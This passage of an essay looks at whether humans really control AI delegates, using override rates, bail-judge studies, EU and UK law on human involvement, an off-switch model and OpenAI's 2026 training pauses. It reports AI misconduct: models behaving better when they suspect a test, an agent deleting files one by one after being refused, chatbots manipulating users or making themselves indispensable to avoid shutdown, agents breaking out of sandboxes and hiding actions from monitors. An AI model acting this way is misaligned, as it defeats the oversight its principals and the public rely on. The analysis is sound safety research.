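Whoever can raise the alarm gains influence too. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes work by Canice Prendergast on clients who complain only when an official refuses them something, much as students protest a grade that is too low but not one that is too high. Suppose the signing ruler's system drafts decisions on 1,000 disability claims, wrongly granting 60 and wrongly refusing 10. If all the wrongly refused applicants complain and nobody else does, she hears about only 10 of the 70 errors. A system that drafts decisions to avoid complaints will grant a growing number of doubtful claims, following the applicants' wishes instead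 of hers. Cameron and Gordon also discuss a model in which an extreme watcher sounds the alarm so often that the principal stops listening.

In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) criticise both the assumption that complexity defeats legislators and the assumption that legislators control officials because they have the means to do so. They argue that a legislature that can still reward and punish officials loses control by delegating only when the officials know so much more than it does that it can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones. They thought Congress had enough sources of information to avoid this. Similarly, the signing ruler's right to dismiss the system is a real threat only if she would find out when to use it.

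### How to tell the two apart

More years of smooth cooperation would fit both explanations, so an observer has to make a change that would have different results under each. The observer could change what the principal wants, tell the delegate, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Another option is to change whether the delegate expects anyone to check.

The table applies "anticipation" and "neglect" to the ruler. Under "anticipation", the system adjusts its drafts to the corrections it expects from her. Under "neglect", she controls nothing, and the system's own aims happen to match hers. Each decision has two options, and the figures are the probability that a draft gives her the option she wants.

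| Situation | Anticipation | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| She reverses her wishes and the system knows | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| The system believes that nobody will read its drafts | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The 0.15 follows from the 0.85 above it. A system that doesn't respond to her keeps choosing the same options, so if 85 in 100 suited her before she reversed her wishes, only 15 will suit her afterwards. The 0.75 and 0.50 are invented, and a real system might adjust more or less.

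Suppose the observer initially thinks anticipation and neglect are equally likely. In an ordinary year, a draft that suits the ruler has the same probability under both explanations, so even a hundred such drafts leave the odds at 1 to 1. After the ruler reverses her wishes, a draft that suits her is 0.75 / 0.15 = 5 times as likely under anticipation as under neglect. One such draft moves the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of anticipation. A second, if independent of the first, moves them to 25 to 1, which is a probability of about 96 percent.

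In the bottom row, where the system thinks nobody is reading, an unwelcome draft is 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.3 times as likely under anticipation as under neglect. Such a draft is therefore evidence that the system had been avoiding unwelcome drafts because she might read them.

In politics, the principal's wishes rarely change while everything else stays the same. Katzmann objected that public attitudes shifted at the same time as the subcommittee, so a change in the FTC's behaviour would not have shown whether it was following the subcommittee or the public. The delegate may also take time to respond, as Weingast and Moran said of the FTC's pending cases, so an observer who stops too early may mistake a slow response for no response.

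### Why an AI system complies

An AI system may comply with its principal because it has the goal of carrying out whatever the principal decides, because it expects correction, or for some other reason. We can help separate these cases by looking at how the ruler's system responds when she changes her mind and when it expects no review. If its goal is to carry out her decisions, it will follow her new wishes and draft just as faithfully when it expects no review. If it complies because it expects correction, it will follow her new wishes but become less careful when it thinks she isn't reading. A system that has learned to imitate the decisions of earlier governments may suit her for years and then fail to respond when she wants something new. A system that agrees with her policies on their merits would behave in the same way, since it shares her present goals without deferring to her.

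"Expects" needn't imply anything about consciousness here. It means that the system's output depends on signs of whether someone will check and correct it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert behaviour by language models, such as secretly breaking rules. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert behaviour less common and that its absence made it more common. This does not show that the models feared correction, because they might simply have learned that test-like situations call for careful answers. The finding also does not establish how often covert behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

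It is harder to test whether a system behaves well when nobody is looking if the system can recognise the test. The ruler might tell it that nobody will read this month's drafts, and then secretly read them all. If it recognises the arrangement as a test, its drafts will be as good as ever, and she may wrongly conclude that supervision makes no difference. She would therefore learn more from a drop in quality than from no drop. Testing whether the system follows a change in her wishes is less vulnerable to this problem, since she can really change them, though a system might still follow her more closely when it suspects that someone is checking.

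### When anticipation is only a guess

A delegate's anticipation of the principal's decisions gives her control only if it depends on what she really wants and would do. Suppose an AI system never drafts an inheritance tax because it expects the ruler to refuse one. If she would refuse it, and the system would draft one soon after she changed her mind, then her wishes determine the outcome even if she has never mentioned the tax. But if she would gladly have signed one, the outcome is due to the system's mistake about what she wants.

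The system can also guess a ruler's preferences correctly without her being in control. Suppose it withholds 12 proposals that it expects her to reject, and she would have rejected 9 of them. She can't correct the other 3 omissions unless she learns of them, and complaints are unlikely to help because few people protest about a proposal they never saw. If her views change, the system may keep acting on her old ones. The omissions stay under her control only if the system receives new information about her and changes what it leaves out in response.

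Her ability to react matters as well. The firm might believe that she would cancel its contract over a bad draft, even though a clause prevents her from doing so. While the firm believes this, its drafts may follow her wishes closely, and Nagel would count that influence as power. But she would lose it as soon as the firm's lawyers read the clause.

The political scientist Douglas Arnold, quoted by Cameron and Gordon, made a bolder claim about voters. Legislators avoid votes that a future challenger could use to anger citizens who currently pay no attention, and Arnold thought it fair to say that those citizens control the legislators. He is right when challengers would raise the issue and voters would punish the legislator for it. Otherwise, legislators are guessing at opinions nobody has formed yet, and a cautious one may act on opinions that voters would never hold.

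Even if a system accurately predicts what a ruler would reject, her preferences may determine only part of the outcome. Suppose there are five possible fuel tax rates, and she would reject the highest and the lowest. The system will propose one of the other three, and if she would sign any of them, the system chooses the rate.

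## What do approval and override rates show?

In an ordinary year, the signing ruler changes 5 of the system's 100 drafts. The *override rate* is the share of an AI system's proposals that a human reviewer rejects or changes, so hers is 5 percent and her approval rate is 95 percent. These figures are easy to collect because software can record every click. But a reviewer who checks nothing will have a high approval rate, just like one who checks everything and finds little wrong.

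Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad. The table compares four reviewers. The 13.6 percent in the second row is the share of dangerous commands that people stopped in a 2026 experiment with a coding assistant.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected (of 20) | Good proposals rejected (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad proposal | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 13.6% of bad proposals | 2.7 | 0 | 99.7% |
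| Rejects 2% at random, without reading | 0.4 | 19.6 | 98.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who misses most of the bad proposals differ by only 1.7 percentage points. The reviewer who rejects at random has the same approval rate as the perfect one but approves almost every bad proposal.

The small gap would still be informative if an observer knew that 20 proposals were bad. Usually nobody knows, since finding the bad ones is the reviewer's job. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good ones that she rejects by mistake. Then

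override rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f.

An approval or override rate alone cannot determine how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often she rejects good proposals. Even if she never rejects a good proposal, an override rate of 3 percent fits both a reviewer who catches every error of a system that is wrong 3 percent of the time and one who catches 13.6 percent of the errors of a system that is wrong 22 percent of the time. Similarly, the ruler changed 5 of 15 unwelcome drafts, but someone who saw only the changes might think there had been just 5 unwelcome drafts.

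### Permission prompts in a coding assistant

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In its manual setting, it asks for approval first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. When the assistant instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

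Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people read plans but click through commands by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also contains more choices that a user might want to make differently, so b could be much higher for plans. The two requests also give the user different amounts of information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares designs for these prompts and finds that the most common kind, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information,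 with some reports involving both. Since the collection includes only reports of damage, it can't show how often review prevents it.

The 97 percent also leaves out every command that nobody had to approve. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Users who tire of the prompts can turn them off, which removes their later commands from the statistic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

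To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

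The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers as a second line of defence behind the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, where the company would have needed them most. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, or 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked. If human and machine errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

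There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers, so the conclusion suits its product. The testers worked in a test environment that didn't put their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do harm. Each saw only one obviously dangerous command, so the results reveal little about subtle errors. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Its earlier post did give that figure for an earlier version of the check, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees.

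That post also reported that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the assistant went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The 13.6 percent therefore describes people clicking through a long paid session rather than the best that human review can achieve. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline from 17 to 5 percent, since all the testers worked in it.

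Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own setting, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Such inattention can make sense for the individual. If 2 commands in 100 are bad and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a user who checks every command spends 25 minutes for each bad one she finds. If undoing the damage would take her 10 minutes, she saves time by not checking, even if the damage also affects other people. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how such choices by many users can settle into a pattern that lowers standards for all of them. The model is theoretical, so it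 doesn't show how many people have stopped checking.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Governments adopted human review as a safeguard well before language models could draft decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, though most research suggested that people couldn't do so reliably. He argued that the policies gave a "false sense of security" and let agencies adopt faulty tools. They also let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff, which is a problem for theories of meaningful human control. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works and win public approval before using an algorithm.

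Much of the older research concerned *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Newer, better systems would be wrong less often, but a wrong answer from a system that is usually right may be harder to notice, so the finding is not necessarily out of date.

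The best evidence against encouraging reviewers to disagree more comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicted misconduct (failure to appear in court or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. The judges often overrode it.

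A judge might release more people than the algorithm recommends simply because she is more lenient, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Angelova and her colleagues therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges had therefore released defendants much like those whom strict judges detained.

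On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the mean rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random whom to overrule. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm and seemed to make good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

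The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates alone would not have shown which judges were skilled.

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data start in October 2016 and the algorithm produced risk scores, not written drafts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to officials who review a language model's work.

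A judge who detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released controls whether he goes home that night, even if her reasons are poor. But her legal task is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. If her overrides do no better than chance, she isn't reliably achieving that goal, so on Chin and colleagues' definition she lacks control over misconduct. Override rates are therefore evidence about her control of individual cases, but assessing her control over misconduct requires looking at how good her overrides are.

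Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing partisan re-election contests became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

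Frequent disagreement also doesn't mean that the advice has little effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a bail tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. They may have wanted the same outcome anyway in many of those cases, so the 70 percent doesn't measure the tool's influence. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* came closer to measuring it by comparing cases where bail judges received recommendations with cases where they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

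### What counts as a human decision in law

Some legal protections apply only if no person really made the decision, so lawyers also need to tell real review from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises.

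Someone who merely rubber-stamps a system's output is formally part of the process but provides no meaningful oversight. A firm might nonetheless hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts that article, which depends on whether a human took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

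In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but kept the details and weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

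The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be the decision, because the score played a "determining role". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people in OQ's position would face a gap in legal protection. The agency would not have to explain an automated decision because the bank had made it, and the bank generally did not have the details to explain the score.

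Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judgment depends on that factual finding. The court had a reason to treat the score as decisive, since doing so closed the gap in protection. But like any rate of agreement, the finding doesn't establish that the loan officer had no judgement of her own, because an officer who studied each file and thought low scorers too risky would also refuse almost all of them.

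British law now addresses the reviewer's role more directly. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated when it came about with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The provisions took full effect on 5 February 2026.

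The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision and obtain human intervention. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that people would lose the general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, and would keep it only for decisions that used especially sensitive data.

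For the intelligence services, the Act has a weaker test. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment had such an opportunity, including the 910 who approved the dangerous command.

In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published findings on how employers used automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* indicated otherwise. In one case, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review everyone, but she concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button.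 Its test is whether someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

One hiring process can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and an average override rate would hide this. Suppose the tool rates 80 of 200 candidates green and 120 red. The manager reads all the green applications, turns down 12 and rejects every red at a glance. Her override rate is 6 percent overall, but 15 percent for the greens and zero for the reds.

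The boundary remains uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticised the Act for leaving "meaningful" vague and warned that formal human involvement might be enough to avoid its safeguards. The ICO put draft guidance on the new rules out for consultation.

### Testing the reviewer

An organisation can learn more about its oversight by planting errors for overseers to catch than by counting approvals. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether oversight meets the AI Act. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an overseer could intervene, by checking that she has been trained and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure how often they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

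An organisation can estimate c, the catch rate, which the approval rate doesn't show, by planting errors in a reviewer's queue. Suppose it plants 20 bad proposals and she catches none. If she normally caught 14 percent or more, the chance of her missing all 20 would be under 5 percent, so her true rate is probably lower. If she catches 10 of the 20 and also rejects 4 proposals that were really bad, there were probably about 8 real errors, and 4 got through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Her measured catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot or if she is warned about the test. The organisation should also plant errors late in a session, since the testers' performance had fallen by more than two thirds after 50 prompts.

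Time per decision is easier to measure, and it mainly shows when real review was impossible. The 1.2 seconds that journalists reported for Cigna's doctors is too short to consider a medical claim. Two minutes would be long enough, but the doctor might not spend them on the claim. The time needed for each decision also limits how many AI systems a person can oversee, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) relates to a manager's span of control. Someone who supervises 12 AI agents, each asking for approval 10 times an hour, has 30 seconds for each request and no time for anything else.

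The quality of overrides matters as much as their number. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, each between two options, and 20 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 30. The first reverses 18 wrong recommendations and 12 right ones, which leaves 2 + 12 = 14 errors. The second picks 30 at random, so on average she reverses 6 wrong ones and 24 right ones, which leaves 14 + 24 = 38 errors. With no reviewer there would have been 20. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them correct a mistake.

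The approvals need checking too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to do this. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have someone audit a sample of their agreements. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that written reasons are probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, though researchers still need to find out which kinds improve decisions. But a reviewer could ask a language model to write her reasons, so a judgement recorded beforehand is harder to fake.

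The most direct measure is how much the reviewer changes outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harms. An organisation could let a random half of its low-stakes cases through without review and compare the results with those of the reviewed half. In the example with 100 recommendations, the better reviewer prevents 6 errors and the other adds 18. The comparison may still underrate a reviewer whose presence keeps the system's proposals acceptable. Unless the system could tell which cases nobody would check, its proposals would stay acceptable in the unreviewed half too.

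Even when a user is right to reject an AI agent's action, the rejection may not prevent the outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies them permission. That is often useful, but the user may have objected to the purpose of the action and not just to the command. For example, if a user refuses to let an assistant delete a folder, it might delete the files one at a time with commands she has already approved. The log would then show an override even though the files were deleted.

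## Is the one in control the one who could reverse the decision?

A reviewer who approves every proposal might still be in control if she could refuse a bad one. On this view, the person in control is whoever could veto a decision before it takes effect, undo it afterwards, or dismiss the delegate who made it, even if that person never does any of these. The signing ruler seems to be in control by this standard, since she may refuse any draft and can dismiss the system by decree.

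These powers differ in strength. A veto leaves things as they were. A later reversal works only if there is still something to go back to, so the ruler can repeal a tax but can't bring back a demolished hospital. Dismissal changes only later decisions.

### Rights that nobody uses

Economists have used this idea to explain what ownership is. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract covers every eventuality. They called the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open the *residual rights of control*, and they defined owning an asset as having those rights over it.

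Suppose a publisher orders 5,000 copies of a book from a printer, and the contract doesn't mention a second run. The book sells out, and a second run would bring in £10,000 and cost £2,000. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so the two must bargain, and they might split the £8,000 gain equally. If the publisher owns the press and can hire anyone to operate it, she keeps all £8,000. The second run goes ahead in both cases, but the right to refuse it determines how the gain is divided. A publisher who expects to lose half the gain will also spend less on promoting the book beforehand.

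Republican political philosophers make a similar claim about freedom. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), held that people are dominated when they depend on a relationship in which someone else has power over them and no effective rules constrain its use, regardless of how often that person gives orders.

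Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, replied that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Their reply is partly persuasive when the question is who settles an outcome. Suppose a slave plants beans in his garden. One master would have stopped him from planting anything else, while another doesn't care what grows there and would never have stepped in. Both are masters in Pettit's sense, but only the first controls what grows in the garden. So an unused power to reverse a decision counts as control over it only if the holder would use the power when the decision went against her wishes.

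### A chatbot with an off switch

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, built a formal model of the power to switch a system off. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. The model has five steps:

1. The chatbot acts, for instance by steering the conversation (D₁).
2. The user either tells it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it go on (H = 1).
3. The chatbot decides how to respond (D₂).
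4. It shuts down (S = 0) or it doesn't.
5. The user ends up with some level of benefit or harm, U, where 0 is neutral.

The third and fourth steps are separate because a system may be unable to stop even if it complies, for example if it has started other programs that keep running.

The first of their three conditions is *obedience*, which means that the system shuts down if told to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

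The "do" means that we set the order ourselves instead of waiting to see whether the user gives it. Without the "do", a chatbot that nobody had ever told to stop would count as obedient, even if it would have ignored the order. The condition therefore covers a power that the user never exercises.

*Vigilance* means that the user orders a shutdown (H = 0) whenever, on the information she has, going on is worse for her than shutting down. Carey and Everitt calculate "worse" from how the system really behaves, so it can't avoid the order by hiding bad news. Suppose a system reports every month that all is well, although 3 months in 10 are bad. A good month is worth 1 to the user and a bad one −4. Because the report is always the same, it doesn't help her tell good months from bad. The average month is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a vigilant user would shut the system down despite its clean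 record.

*Caution* means that shutting down leaves the user, on average, no worse off than neutral, or E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

To see why all three matter, suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from continuing and the other half lose 2. The table compares four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Do harmed users tell it to stop? | Would it stop if told? | Value of stopping | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
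| Meets all three conditions | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opens a new window when told to stop | Yes | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| Talks harmed users out of leaving | No | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| Has become the only place where users keep their contacts and records | No, since leaving costs more | Yes | −4 | −0.5 |

Each failure leaves users where they would be with no off switch. If all three conditions hold, the average can't fall below zero. Whenever going on would be worse than stopping, the user gives the order and the system stops, so she does at least as well as she would by always stopping. With caution, always stopping averages zero or better.

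Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they tell it. It works out what each user would really prefer, so it still shuts down whenever it should, and counting satisfied preferences would not reveal a problem. But if a user comes to want simply to be obeyed, her benefit falls to −1, while shutting the chatbot down would have given her 0. A system that serves a user's present wishes well may therefore give her no control.

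They prove that a system keeps serving a person through all such changes of mind that don't make her less vigilant only if the system is obedient and she is vigilant without exception. Obeying almost always is not enough. Suppose a system ignores a shutdown order in one of 1,000 cases and is worth 1 to the user in each of the others. If she would lose 2,000 in that one case, her expected value is 0.999 − 2 = −1.001, so she would be better off without the system.

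### When nobody can afford to use the switch

The fourth chatbot in the table passes the first two conditions. It would stop if told, and its users are right not to tell it, because they would lose 4 if it stopped and 2 if it continued. Carey and Everitt call this a loophole, in which a system avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Requiring caution closes the loophole. Their theorem about changes of mind leaves it open, because the theorem compares a system only with its own shutdown, and almost any outcome is better than a shutdown that ruins the user.

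Dependence can develop without anyone planning it. The ministry that can't feed the cities without its scheduling system became dependent by dismissing its staff. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest that organisations can make switching off a system less disruptive by keeping independent fallback systems, people who still know the work and a tested procedure for the changeover. Similarly, on Lovett's account of domination, a person is easier to dominate the more she would lose by leaving.

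It is hard to check for vigilance and caution because both depend on what is really good for the user, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Carey and Everitt admit that anyone who knew this exactly could simply build a system to pursue it, and would have much less need of an off switch. Still, their conditions can be turned into practical questions. To reverse a decision, a person must

- know that something is wrong,
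- have time to act before the harm spreads,
- be competent to judge what to stop,
- have an alternative she can afford, and
- get her order carried out.

Vigilance requires the first three conditions, caution concerns the fourth, and obedience is the fifth. Small weaknesses add up, so if each condition held four times in five, given that the earlier ones held, she would reverse only about a third of bad decisions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

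### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI is a useful test of these conditions because it twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

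Accounts differ on when and why the second pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* links it to a research model that used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, so an 11-day pause must have begun around 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer.

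Knowledge was the weakest condition. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident starts on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For about six weeks, then, the warning signs that some people at the company had seen didn't reach those with the authority to act on them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

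OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This helps because staff are now meant to stop the activity when in doubt. But an agent that acts every ten seconds could still take 360 actions in that hour, and the hour begins only when the monitoring detects something.

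Competence is harder to judge from outside. During the second pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its ability to judge when to stop a model would then depend partly on other models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

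OpenAI could stop for days or weeks, though it spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". A longer pause would be harder for a company whose rivals carried on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, and withdrew the commitment in February 2026.

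OpenAI says its orders to pause were carried out. But these were orders to engineers about the company's own computers, so they don't show whether a model would have obeyed an instruction to stop. Pausing also didn't undo what had already happened. Agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The episode shows that managers could halt training once they were alarmed, but for much of the summer they didn't know enough to be alarmed.

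### Stopping without steering

OpenAI's managers could have stopped the training, but so could its electricity suppliers, or enough of its engineers by walking out. Officials could too if a proposed law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, mentioned on a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gave them a switch. But being able to stop the training would not mean that any of these people decided what the models learned. The main difficulty with the test is that if control belongs to whoever could stop a process, a process can have many controllers and still produce a result that none of them wants.

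The sociologist James Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971). Suppose three ministers must all agree before a law passes. Only the full group can pass it, and it fails if any minister leaves, so each minister's power to prevent action is 1. Seven groups, counting the empty one, can't pass the law. Each minister can turn only one of these into a winning group, by joining the other two, so her power to initiate action is 1/7. Under majority rule, both figures are 1/2, so requiring unanimity increases each minister's power to block a law but reduces her power to get one passed.

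Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer another way to measure the difference. They propose it as part of a goal for AI systems, but it works as a yardstick for people too. For each goal that a person might have, let C be her chance of attaining it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ ΣC²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Ignoring delay, someone who can only let a process run or stop it has two goals within reach, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose any of 16 directions for it has 4 bits. If the stop order works only a third of the time, the first person's power falls to log₂(1 + 0.33²), or about 0.15 bits. The measure ignores how much each option matters, however. An official who can choose among 16 typefaces for a treaty scores higher than one who can refuse to sign it.

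Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires reliably achieving a goal that one has set. By that definition, someone who can only block a process is in control if all she wants is for nothing to change. If she wants anything else, being able to stop the process only lets her bargain, as the printer could with his press. She may get concessions from whoever directs the process, but someone else still has to propose the alternatives.

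The power to stop a system also doesn't protect its holder from the system's influence on other matters. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would leave it running, because on balance it does her good. The system could pass all three of their tests and still decide how much computing power it got.

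### What the ruler could undo

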